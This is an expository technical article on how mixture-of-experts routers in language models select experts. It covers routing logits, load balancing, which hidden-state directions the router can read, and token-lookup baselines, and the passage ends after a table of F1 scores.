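# What Information Mixture-of-Experts Routers Read When Choosing Experts

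## How a mixture-of-experts layer chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts language model passes each piece of input, or token, through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router picks the experts for each token. This lets developers enlarge a model without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues reported in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. Noam Shazeer and colleagues gave the layer its modern sparse form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), where a layer could have thousands of experts and run a handful of them for each example.

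The word "expert" suggests that each one specializes in a subject, such as medicine or computer code. Whether they do depends on what information the router responds to. Routers are unusually simple parts of a neural network (in most current models, a single matrix), so it may be possible to determine exactly what they respond to.

### From text to the router's input

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Each entry has an embedding, a learned vector of numbers that serves as the token's initial representation. Each layer in turn adds its output to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the residual stream has 2,880 numbers for each token.

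A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions by adding to each token's vector a weighted mixture of content from the tokens so far. The second, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace this network. The model normalises the vector before each part. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) specifies root mean square normalisation, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries and so largely removes the effect of its overall length.

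Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the order of operations in this way, with X for the vectors that enter the layer and Y for those that leave it:

H = X + Attention(Norm(X))

Y = H + Experts(Norm(H))

The router's input is Norm(H). Even in the first layer, attention runs before the router scores the experts, so the router never receives a bare embedding (except, in effect, for the first token of a text, which has nothing before it). The embedding is still one term of the sum, so the hidden vector contains information about the token's identity as well as its context, and Wang and colleagues therefore treat it as a function of both. The equations alone don't show which of the two dominates at a given depth.

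Information about a token's position also reaches the router through attention. The gpt-oss models encode position there with rotary embeddings and don't give the router a separate position number. Half of their attention layers also cover a window of only 128 tokens, so distant text has fewer chances to affect the vector the router receives.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tries to predict routing from the residual stream before each layer's attention. The router receives the stream after attention has updated it, so this mismatch probably makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

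### Scores, selection and weights

The router stores one weight vector wᵢ for each expert i. Its score for that expert, the routing logit, is the dot product of wᵢ with the hidden vector h:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h

Top-k selection then keeps the k experts with the highest logits. The other experts do not run at all for this token. A softmax turns the surviving logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

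gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with j running over the selected experts

y = Σᵢ gᵢ · Expertᵢ(h), with i running over the selected experts

A toy layer with four experts and k = 2 shows the whole procedure. The normalised hidden vector is h = (2, 1, 3).

| Expert | Weight vector | Logit | Selected | Output weight | Routing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | yes | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | no | none | −0.2 |
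| 3 | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | 1.2 | yes | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −1.5 | no | none | −2.7 |

Expert 3's logit, for instance, is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1.2. Experts 1 and 3 have the highest logits, 2 and 1.2, and the softmax of these two values gives them weights of about 0.69 and 0.31.

The last column gives each expert's routing margin, which Lasy and colleagues define as the expert's logit minus the k-th highest logit among the other experts. The layer selects an expert when its margin is positive. For expert 3, the other logits are 2, 1 and −1.5. The second highest is 1, so the margin is 0.2. Selection is all or nothing, but the margin shows how close the decision was to going the other way. If the second coordinate of h rises from 1 to 1.3, expert 2's logit becomes 1.3 and expert 3's becomes 1.26, so the layer selects expert 2 instead of expert 3. A rise to only 1.2 would not change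 the selection. Expert 1, with its margin of 1.0, stays selected in both cases.

Models differ in how they compute the weights. Mixtral and gpt-oss apply the softmax to the selected experts only, as above. OLMoE-1B-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, applies it to all experts and then discards the weights of those not selected, according to *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). This would give experts 1 and 3 weights of about 0.54 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.22 would be discarded. Some other models use a sigmoid instead. All of these functions preserve the order of the logits, so the choice between them affects how much each selected expert contributes but not which experts are selected.

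Some designs also include shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores:

y = Σ Shared(h) + Σᵢ gᵢ · Expertᵢ(h)

One configuration in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) has 2 shared experts, which run for every token, and 64 routed experts, 6 of which run for each token. Shared experts are meant to learn common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues found that using a shared expert made performance slightly worse. Making one of 32 experts shared reduced the number of possible selections per layer from 35,960 to 4,495. Because a shared expert always runs, its use carries no information about the token.

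The routing described so far is "token choice", in which each token goes to the k experts that score highest for it. In "expert choice" routing, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens from the sequence, so which experts process a token depends on the other tokens in the sequence. This makes expert choice awkward for a model that generates text one token at a time, because later tokens are not yet available.

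### Load balancing

A router trained only to help predict the next token tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with a correction for this and one without. In the uncorrected model, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some tokens, but the rest stayed practically unused while still taking up memory. The corrected model reached lower training and validation losses.

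The usual correction is an extra term in the training loss:

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the router's average softmax probability for expert i over the same batch. With four experts and one expert per token, the loss is 1 if the experts are used evenly and 4 if every token goes to one expert with probability 1. Training lowers this term along with the main loss, but with a small multiplier (0.01 in OLMoE) so that it does not outweigh the main loss.

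The effect of the load-balancing loss depends on which tokens make up the batch. If the software computes the loss separately over small batches, and one batch contains mostly mathematics, the loss pushes the router to spread the mathematical tokens over all the experts, which works against having an expert for mathematics. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason to compute the balance over the global batch. Zihan Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods in *Demons in the Detail* (2025). Global balancing produced better models and less even use of experts within a domain, with many experts exceeding a frequency of 0.2 on mathematical training examples. So if a model's routing shows little relation to topic, the balancing rule may be one cause, and the finding may not apply to a model trained differently.

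A newer method balances load without changing the loss. It adds an adjustable bias bᵢ to each expert's score, and the layer selects the experts with the k highest values of zᵢ + bᵢ. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* introduced this method because the gradients of a balancing loss can interfere with learning the main task. The training software adjusts each bias according to how far the expert's load is from an even share. In the version that *Function Over Form* (2026) describes, the adjustment is proportional to that gap. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) instead derives the biases from a quantile over the global batch, so there is no adjustment rate to tune.

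In a model of this kind, the choice of experts depends on the bias as well as the hidden vector h. If expert 2 in the toy layer has a bias of 0.3, its score becomes 1.3 and it displaces expert 3, even though h is unchanged. The bias is the same for every token, so it cannot explain why two tokens go to different experts. It only moves the threshold that each token has to clear, and a routing margin for such a model has to include it.

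### The models behind most of the evidence

Four models appear repeatedly in research on routing, and anyone can download their weights. The figures below come from Muennighoff and colleagues, OpenAI, Jiang and colleagues, the Qwen3-30B-A3B model card from Alibaba's Qwen team, and *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, a comparison of six architectures by Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026). The number of possible selections is the number of ways to pick k experts out of the total.

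| Model | Layers | Length of hidden vector | Experts per layer | k | Possible selections per layer | Parameters, total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion | 6.9 / 1.3 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 35,960 | 20.9 / 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion | 30 / 3 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 4,096 | 8 | 2 | 28 | 47 / 13 billion |

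A Mixtral layer has only 28 possible selections of experts, unusually few, so it cannot distinguish many kinds of token. Mixtral's developers also reportedly built it by "sparse upcycling", which copies the feed-forward network of a finished ordinary model into every expert and then continues training. Wang and colleagues think upcycling is the likely reason Mixtral's experts specialise so little. If they are right, results on Mixtral are a poor guide to models whose experts developed separately from the start.

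OLMoE is the most convenient of the four to study because its developers released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the weights. None of the four uses shared experts, but other models do, such as GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which Ye and colleagues include in their comparison.

### Measuring how well something predicts the choice

The easiest way to find out how much of routing follows from the token is to predict the layer's choices without the hidden vector. For the unigram lookup baseline, a researcher runs the model over a body of text and counts how often the layer selects each expert for each vocabulary item. On new text, the baseline predicts that a token will go to the experts it most often went to before. The bigram version keeps separate counts for each pair of current and previous token.

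A unigram table has one row for "bank", so it makes the same prediction whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Any prediction it gets right could be made from the token alone. A bigram table also uses the previous token, but it needs far more data. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, which form about 40 billion possible pairs, and a count over a million tokens will miss nearly all of them. A small improvement from unigram to bigram is therefore weak evidence that the previous token hardly matters.

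Plain accuracy is a bad way to score these predictions. In gpt-oss-20b a typical expert processes 4/32 of the tokens, or 12.5%, and someone who always answered "not selected" would be right 87.5% of the time. Researchers use F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) with recall (the share of real selections that the prediction finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

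If the layer selects an expert for 100 tokens and the table predicts that expert for 80 tokens, 60 of them correctly, then precision is 0.75 (60/80), recall is 0.60 (60/100) and F1 is about 0.67. Macro-F1 is the mean F1 over all the experts in a layer, so a rarely used expert counts as much as an often used one.

F1 is easy to misread because it has no fixed baseline. Always answering "selected" scores about 0.22 for an expert that takes 12.5% of tokens, but 0.40 for one that takes a quarter of them, as the average Mixtral expert does. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the same answer scores 0.67, as Lasy and colleagues point out when they compare their results with earlier work. Scores from different models or differently built test sets can't be compared without checking this baseline.

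Other studies describe routing across many tokens or layers. A routing profile records each expert's share of all the choices made over a whole text. If three tokens go to experts {1, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the profile for experts 1 to 4 is 3/6, 1/6, 2/6 and 0. An expert path lists the expert chosen for one token at each layer, usually only the one with the highest score. The toy layer's entry in the path would be expert 1.

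### Prediction, recovery and cause

Three questions about routing are easy to run together, partly because the same correlation can look like an answer to any of them.

Researchers can measure how well a property, such as the token, its position or the topic of the text, predicts which experts the router selects. They can use lookup tables or probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden vectors or on features extracted from them, for example by a sparse autoencoder.

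**What can be recovered from the choice?** Here the task is to infer a property, such as token identity, from the selected experts. Being able to predict the selection from the property does not guarantee success at this reverse task, or vice versa. Suppose a layer of gpt-oss-20b routed by token identity alone. A complete lookup table would then predict its choices perfectly. But 201,088 tokens would share 35,960 possible selections, an average of between five and six tokens per selection, so one layer's selection would usually not be enough to identify the token. Identifying it from the selections of all 24 layers might be easy.

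Finding what causes the choice takes algebra or an intervention, which means changing something in the hidden vector and seeing whether the selection changes. Suppose that the third coordinate in the toy layer records whether the text is French, and that French text also tends to have a large first coordinate. Language and the selection of expert 1 then help predict each other. But all four weight vectors have a zero in the third position, so changing that coordinate from 3 to 0 leaves every logit unchanged. The router is reading the first coordinate, which is correlated with language, and ignoring the coordinate that records it.

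Language could still affect the routing indirectly. If earlier layers make the first coordinate large because the text is French, then translating the text would change the routing, even though editing the third coordinate would not.

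## What a linear router can and cannot read

The toy router in the previous section ignored the third coordinate of the hidden vector because every expert's weight there was zero. Real routers have few weights of exactly zero, but they too ignore most of the hidden vector. A layer with 32 experts computes only 32 scores from a vector of two or three thousand numbers, so many different vectors give the same scores.

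### The directions that affect the choice

A linear router computes the logits z = Wh, where h is the hidden vector and each row of the matrix W is the weight vector of one of the E experts. The span of the rows is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of them. Any hidden vector is the sum of a router-visible component, which lies in this span, and a router-blind component, which is perpendicular to it. The router-blind component has a dot product of zero with every row, so it adds nothing to any logit.

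A linear router has one weight row per expert, so with E experts its rows span at most E dimensions of the hidden state. That is at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions (about 6%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 32 of 2,880 (about 1%) in gpt-oss-20b, and 8 of 4,096 (about 0.2%) in Mixtral.

The choice of experts depends on slightly less than this. Top-k selection only compares logits, and the comparison between experts i and j depends on the difference between their rows:

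zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Suppose we add 1 to the third weight of every expert in the toy layer. The third coordinate of h now affects the logits, raising each by 3. But the order of the experts and their softmax weights stay the same.

The differences between a router's E rows span at most E − 1 dimensions. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, isolated these dimensions by subtracting the average row from every row. In all four models they examined, this left exactly E − 1 independent directions (63 for an OLMoE model with 64 experts). The hidden vector's coordinates along those directions were enough to reproduce every expert selection exactly.

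A router uses at most E − 1 directions to choose between experts, and it could work with far fewer. *MoRE* (2026) describes a router that uses r dimensions to choose among 2ʳ experts, so seven dimensions would be enough to pick one expert out of 128. Each expert's weight vector is a different pattern of plus and minus signs, and the expert whose signs match those of the input gets the top score.

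Linearity also limits how a router can combine two properties. Suppose that being French adds one fixed vector to h, being code adds another, and nothing in h represents the combination. Then a router without biases can't send English prose and French code to one set of experts, and English code and French prose to a different set of the same size. If it did, some expert a would be only in the first set and some expert b only in the second. Expert a would have to outscore b on English prose and on French code, and therefore on the sum of those two hidden vectors. By the same reasoning, b would have to outscore a on the sum of the vectors for English code and French prose. But the two sums are the same vector, and a and b can't each outscore the other on it.

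An earlier nonlinear layer can compute the combination and add it to the residual stream in a direction the router reads. Linearity therefore limits what the router can compute itself, but not which properties can influence it.

There is some evidence that training puts useful information where the router can read it. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, trained small language models of GPT-2 size with eight experts per layer. One version had no router and used eight fixed coordinates of the hidden vector directly as logits. It scored 39.0% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, compared with 38.5% for a learned router, 38.9% for a frozen random matrix used as the router, and 32.8% for picking experts at random. The hidden vectors had apparently adapted to whichever directions determined the routing. Nobody has shown this at the size of the models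 in the previous section, but it suggests that a router can get important information even if it reads only a few directions of the hidden vector.

### What normalisation and biases change

In the form that *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives, the root mean square normalisation before the router is

Norm(x) = α ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Here RMS(x) is the typical size of the entries of x, α holds a learned gain for each dimension, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gains are constant after training, so we can fold them into the router weights using wᵢ · (α ⊙ x) = (α ⊙ wᵢ) · x. They change which directions of the raw residual stream the router reads, but not how many. Splitting the raw stream into visible and blind parts therefore requires the rescaled rows α ⊙ wᵢ.

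Dividing by RMS(x) lets the blind directions affect the logits indirectly, because RMS(x) depends on every entry of the vector. If the blind part of the raw stream grows, every logit shrinks by the same factor. The order of the logits doesn't change, so a router without biases selects the same experts, but a softmax will spread the output weights more evenly among them.

When each expert has a bias, the size of the logits affects which experts the router selects. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) reports that the router of gpt-oss-20b has learned biases. In the toy layer, expert 2, with its bias of 0.3, led expert 3 by 1.3 to 1.2. If h doubles in length, their scores become 2.3 and 2.4, and expert 3 wins. So in a model with biases, a large blind component in the raw stream can change the selection by shrinking the logits relative to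 the biases.

Some models apply a sigmoid, which squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1, and then add the bias. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) both describe this method. In these models, adding the same amount to every logit can change which experts are chosen. For example, if two experts have logits of 2 and 1, their sigmoids are 0.88 and 0.73, and a bias of 0.1 on the second expert is too small to put it ahead. If both logits increase by 2, the sigmoids become 0.98 and 0.95, and the same bias puts the second expert ahead. The limit for these models is therefore E dimensions instead of E − 1.

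### Separating the visible from the blind

Ye and colleagues compute the two components with a singular value decomposition, which writes the router matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden vectors, and Σ lists how strongly the router responds to each of them. Ye and colleagues keep every direction with a non-zero strength and project the hidden vector onto those directions:

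h_visible = V Vᵀ h

h_blind = h − V Vᵀ h

For the toy layer, V covers the first two coordinates, so h = (2, 1, 3) splits into (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The method has no settings to tune and requires no training.

Projecting a hidden state onto the router's row space keeps every direction the router responds to, however weakly. It also keeps the component that all the rows share, which usually can't affect which experts are selected. This shared component may be large in models trained with a load-balancing loss. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between the router rows of one such model, against 0.13 to 0.32 in a matched model trained without the loss.

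Ye and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict the highest-scoring expert from one component at a time, at the current layer and the next.

| Component given to the probe | Accuracy for the current layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | about 99% | about 35% |
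| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% accuracy on the visible component is mainly a check on the method, because that component contains everything needed to compute the logits. The blind component cannot influence the current layer's scores, yet a probe can use it to predict the top expert 67% of the time. This is possible because both components come from the same token in the same context, so they vary together, as the language coordinate and the first coordinate did in the toy example. A successful probe on a hidden vector is therefore weak evidence about what the router reads.

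The visible component seems to contain more information about the next layer's choice than Ye and colleagues suggest when they say it has almost none. Predictions from it are right 35% of the time, while random guessing among 32 to 128 experts would be right 1% to 3% of the time.

They also conclude that the experts turn blind content into the visible signal for the next layer. This may happen, but the probe results can be explained without it. The next router has different rows, so a direction that is blind at one layer can be visible at the next even if no expert changes the content along it. The blind component changes little from layer to layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers.

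The two components also differ greatly in size. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible component has at most 32 dimensions and the blind one at least 2,848, so a probe on the blind component has far more input dimensions. This difference also affects the finding that language, token identity and position are easier to recover from the blind component.

Labzin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the E − 1 directions that affect selection with an equal number of principal components, the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most. They trained linear decoders of the same size to reconstruct the router's logits from each set, then measured the share of the selected experts that each decoder recovered.

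| Model | Number of directions | Recovered from the router's directions | Recovered from principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 31 | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| OLMoE | 63 | 99.8% | 66.9% |
| Phi-tiny | 15 | 98.9% | 40.5% |
| IBM model with shared experts | 61 | 99.8% | 58.9% |

The principal components were nevertheless much easier to predict from one layer to the next. Linear models explained 79% to 86% of their variance, compared with 37% to 54% for the router's coordinates. So the most prominent and stable parts of the hidden vector overlap with what the router reads, but they leave out much of it.

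Labzin and colleagues also varied the number of directions in OLMoE, this time predicting each layer's router coordinates from the layer before. The share of selected experts they recovered rose from 32% with 2 directions to 57% with 16 and 70% with all 63. The gains did not level off after a small number of directions. Even the full set fell short of 100% because the prediction between layers introduces errors.

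### Do the largest activations decide the routing?

Ye and colleagues argue that routers mostly amplify the dimensions of the hidden vector that are already large. For each dimension, they averaged its absolute value over about 500,000 tokens, and they averaged the absolute value of the router's weights on that dimension over all experts. The correlation between the two averages was about 0.6, but it ranged across models and layers from 0.11 in an early layer of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

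This correlation doesn't establish that large dimensions decide the choice. A dimension could be large for every token but hardly vary, so it would act like a fixed bias and could not separate one token from another. All the experts could also have similar weights on it, so it would shift every logit by about the same amount. Averages of absolute size can't distinguish these cases from one in which the dimension steers tokens to different experts.

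The next experiment is more informative about variation between tokens. Ye and colleagues trained probes on only the largest 2% of dimensions, about 40 in OLMoE. These probes predicted the top expert with 31% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1% to 6% for probes on a random 2% of dimensions. Accuracy levelled off at the largest 2% to 5% of dimensions. Scale may partly explain the low random baseline, since logistic regression with the usual penalty on large coefficients makes little use of small-valued inputs unless they are rescaled first. In gpt-oss-20b, 2% is about 58 dimensions, more than the 32 the router can read.

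These probes don't support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the large dimensions are "causally sufficient" to drive the routing decision. A probe has its own weights, not the router's, and its accuracy measures only how well its inputs predict the expert. The blind component has exactly zero causal effect on the current choice, yet it would also count as causally sufficient by this standard, because it allowed about 67% accuracy, better than most of the probes on the largest dimensions.

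Unlike the blind component, the large dimensions contribute to the router's scores, because the router has substantial weights on them. We don't know whether they would be enough by themselves to determine which experts the router selects. One could test this by keeping those dimensions, replacing the others with their average values, applying the router's own weights and counting how often the selection stays the same.

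*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports a test of this type on an unusual design in which the router receives a separate state vector as well as the hidden vector. The test measures the router's direct dependence on the state, without using a probe. Removing the state's contribution to the logits, with everything else fixed, changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in a model based on SmolLM2 and 69.9% in one based on Gemma.

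Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary routers. At the tenth layer of several models, they kept only the leading principal components of the router's input and rechecked the choices over 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-place expert changed for more than 40% of tokens, even with 1,200 of 2,048 directions kept. Some of these changes will be harmless, because two experts that swap sixth and seventh place both still run if k is 8. But the result indicates that directions with little variance affect the lower-ranked choices, which probes for the top expert alone, like those of Ye and colleagues, would miss.

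### Similar vectors get similar scores

If two hidden vectors are close together, a linear router has to give them similar logits. The simplest statement of this is

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden vectors of two tokens, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Wang and colleagues prove a version that takes account of where the data lie. Let Π be the projection onto the leading principal directions of the hidden vectors. The difference hᵢ − hⱼ is the sum of a part along those directions and a remainder. Applying W to each part and using the triangle inequality gives

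‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

When nearly all the variation lies along the leading directions, the last term is small, so two tokens that are close in those directions must receive similar logits.

The inequality sets only an upper limit on the distance between logits. In the toy layer, (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) are far apart but get identical logits because they differ only in a blind direction. Vectors that differ in a visible direction can get very different logits. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of five models, using pairs of tokens from 16 web texts. Pairs with similar hidden vectors always had similar logits, but the logits of pairs with dissimilar vectors ranged from nearly equal to very different, so a plot of logit distance against hidden distance formed a triangle.

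The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage. The triangle shows that it isn't necessary, since many pairs have similar logits but not similar hidden vectors. The limit was also loose in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The actual differences between logits were far below it, and the refined version was only slightly tighter than the simple one.

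Nearly equal logits don't guarantee the same experts, because a small change can push an expert across the cutoff. Labzin and colleagues show that the selected set stays the same if no logit changes by as much as γ/2, where γ is the routing margin of the lowest-scoring selected expert. In the toy layer, γ is expert 3's margin of 0.2, so any change of less than 0.1 per logit is safe. The longest weight vector has a length of about 1.12, so moving h by less than 0.1/1.12, or about 0.09, in any direction cannot change the selection. The safe distance is smaller for a token with a smaller margin.

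Wang and colleagues infer from their bound that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden vectors, not from the routing mechanism. Mohamud and colleagues' results fit this view, since their frozen random routers worked about as well as learned ones. But the bound holds for any matrix W, so it can't be used to determine which similarities affect routing. Two tokens might be alike in grammar and different in topic, and the rows of W determine which of those properties, if either, affects their scores.

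### Directions that all tokens share

Hidden vectors in the same layer often share a large component. If the router responds to that component more for some experts than others, it favours those experts for every token. A load-balancing loss penalises this, and Wang and colleagues derive how the penalty should change the router.

They write each hidden vector as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the same for all tokens and the ξᵢ average to zero. They use a simplified loss, the squared distance between the average softmax output and an even share of 1/E for each expert. When the logits are small, the softmax is nearly linear:

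softmax(z) ≈ 1/E + (z − average of z)/E

Averaged over all tokens, the contributions of the ξᵢ cancel. What remains of the loss is proportional to

Σₑ (wₑ · μ − average of w · μ)²

where e runs over the experts. This is zero when wₑ · μ is the same for every expert. The shared component then moves all logits equally and has no effect on which experts are selected. The derivation depends on small logits and on a router that only has to balance the load. In real training the router must also help predict the next token, so Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be partial.

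Wang and colleagues examined whether the router in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the main direction shared by different tokens' hidden vectors. These vectors became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not become noticeably more alike. The router's weights were also less aligned with the main shared direction than with the next two principal directions. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also trained with a balancing loss, showed the same weak alignment. Wang and colleagues did not find this suppression in Arcee AI's Trinity Mini or Moonshot AI's Moonlight, which both balance load with adjustable biases.

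The loss may not explain the difference, because these models also differ in other ways. Trinity Mini and Moonlight both used Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), whereas gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite used AdamW. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) points out this overlap between optimiser and loss. Trinity Mini's hidden vectors also did not grow more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The Trinity report describes an additional balancing loss within each sequence, so the family may not be entirely free of such losses.

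Wang and colleagues measured suppression by the size of the router's weights along the shared direction, but their derivation only requires those weights to be equal across experts. A router with large but equal weights along that direction would meet this requirement and still appear to have failed at suppression.

There is also a simple reason why a model with adjustable biases might not need to suppress the shared direction. Hernanz splits each logit into an offset that is the same for all tokens and a part that depends on the token:

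wᵢ · h = wᵢ · c + wᵢ · (h − c)

where c is the average hidden vector of the batch. The offset wᵢ · c acts just like a bias. An adjustable bias can cancel it by moving the other way, and the router's weights can stay as they are.

Hernanz observed this in small models with 55 and 108 million active parameters. When Muon trained the rest of the network, the inputs to the first router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 in the smaller model, against 0.07 with AdamW. The biases took hundreds of steps to cancel the resulting preference, and in the meantime the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. Subtracting the batch average from the router's input removed the overload and changed the training loss by less than 0.003, which is direct evidence that the shared direction caused the imbalance. The difference between Muon and AdamW also shows that the optimiser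 can change how strong the shared direction is, so comparing gpt-oss-20b with Trinity Mini can't isolate the effect of the balancing loss. That would require models that differ only in that loss.

The shared part, μ, depends on the batch. In a batch of only mathematics, μ includes whatever marks a text as mathematical, so it can change a lot from one small batch to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest that this variation keeps the router from finding the informative directions, which would explain why balancing over small batches weakens specialisation by subject, but they did not train models to test this.

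## How much of the choice the token itself predicts

The token predicts about half of the selected experts in some layers and less than a third in others. Earlier results had suggested a stronger dependence. Several groups that trained mixture-of-experts models between 2022 and 2024 saw signs that the choice of experts depends mostly on the token, whatever text surrounds it, and one group concluded that context hardly mattered. Such a dependence is possible because the token's embedding is one term of the sum that the router receives.

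### Token patterns in early models

ST-MoE (Zoph et al., 2022) has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) reports that Zoph and colleagues found syntactic specialisation only in the encoder's experts. Today's language models usually have only a decoder, so this result gave little reason to expect token-based routing in them.

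Jiang and colleagues found no obvious relation between experts and topics in Mixtral and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. Muennighoff and colleagues measured vocabulary specialisation in OLMoE, or how consistently each vocabulary item goes to the same expert. Antoine and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the same token often went to the same expert regardless of context. Such findings show that tokens tend to go to certain experts, but not how much of the choice the token accounts for.

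### OpenMoE and context-independent specialisation

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) went further in *OpenMoE*, concluding that their model "simply routes based on the Token ID". Their main model has 24 layers, and every sixth is a mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, two of which process each token. Having seen no significant differences between layers, they plotted where particular tokens went at the third of these mixture-of-experts layers. The token "ed" went mostly to a few experts, although it can end words as different as "preferred" and "led". So did "an", which can be a whole word or the start of "another". They called this pattern context-independent specialisation.

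Related tokens also tended to share an expert. The ten most common tokens at expert 30 included "have", "has" and "had", and those at expert 31 included "can", "will" and "would". Expert 21 appeared to prefer mathematics and code. Xue and colleagues think this is because it received many equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both.

The same lists contain evidence that the token alone does not determine the choice. The line break is among the ten most common tokens for most of the 32 experts, but if only the token mattered, every line break would go to the same two experts in a layer. Unless the lists merge several vocabulary items that look alike in print, something besides the token must also affect the choice. Load balancing may be the reason, because sending every line break in a code-heavy corpus to the same two experts could overload them.

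To check that the pattern extended beyond their examples, Xue and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the routing decisions for each token with more than 128 occurrences. They took a large value as a sign that context did not matter, which makes sense if the deviation is across experts. It would then be zero for a token that uses all 32 experts equally, since each gets a share of 1/32, and about 0.12 for a token that always uses the same two, since each of those gets half and the others get nothing. Most tokens had fairly large values, and the values were larger for tokens than for positions in the sequence.

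Xue and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The router's preferred experts for the tokens "ed" and "an" were almost the same in all of them, even though the developers had meanwhile cut the share of code in the training data from about 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. They infer that the routing settled during the warm-up at the very start of training, but the timing is a guess because they kept a checkpoint only every 200 billion tokens.

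They found the same specialisation in DeepSeekMoE, an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but not in Mixtral. Like Wang and colleagues, they suspect upcycling explains the difference. An upcycled model starts as an ordinary network that has already been trained to represent meaning in context, so its router can respond to more than the token as soon as it starts to learn.

### Testing the claim with lookup tables

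Lasy and colleagues computed lookup baselines, which come closer than a plot of a token's most frequent experts to measuring how often the token alone would predict the router's choice. They used about a million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and scored the predictions by macro-F1.

| Model and layer | Current token only | Current and previous token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 11 | 0.564 | 0.633 |
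| gpt-oss-20b, layer 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 |

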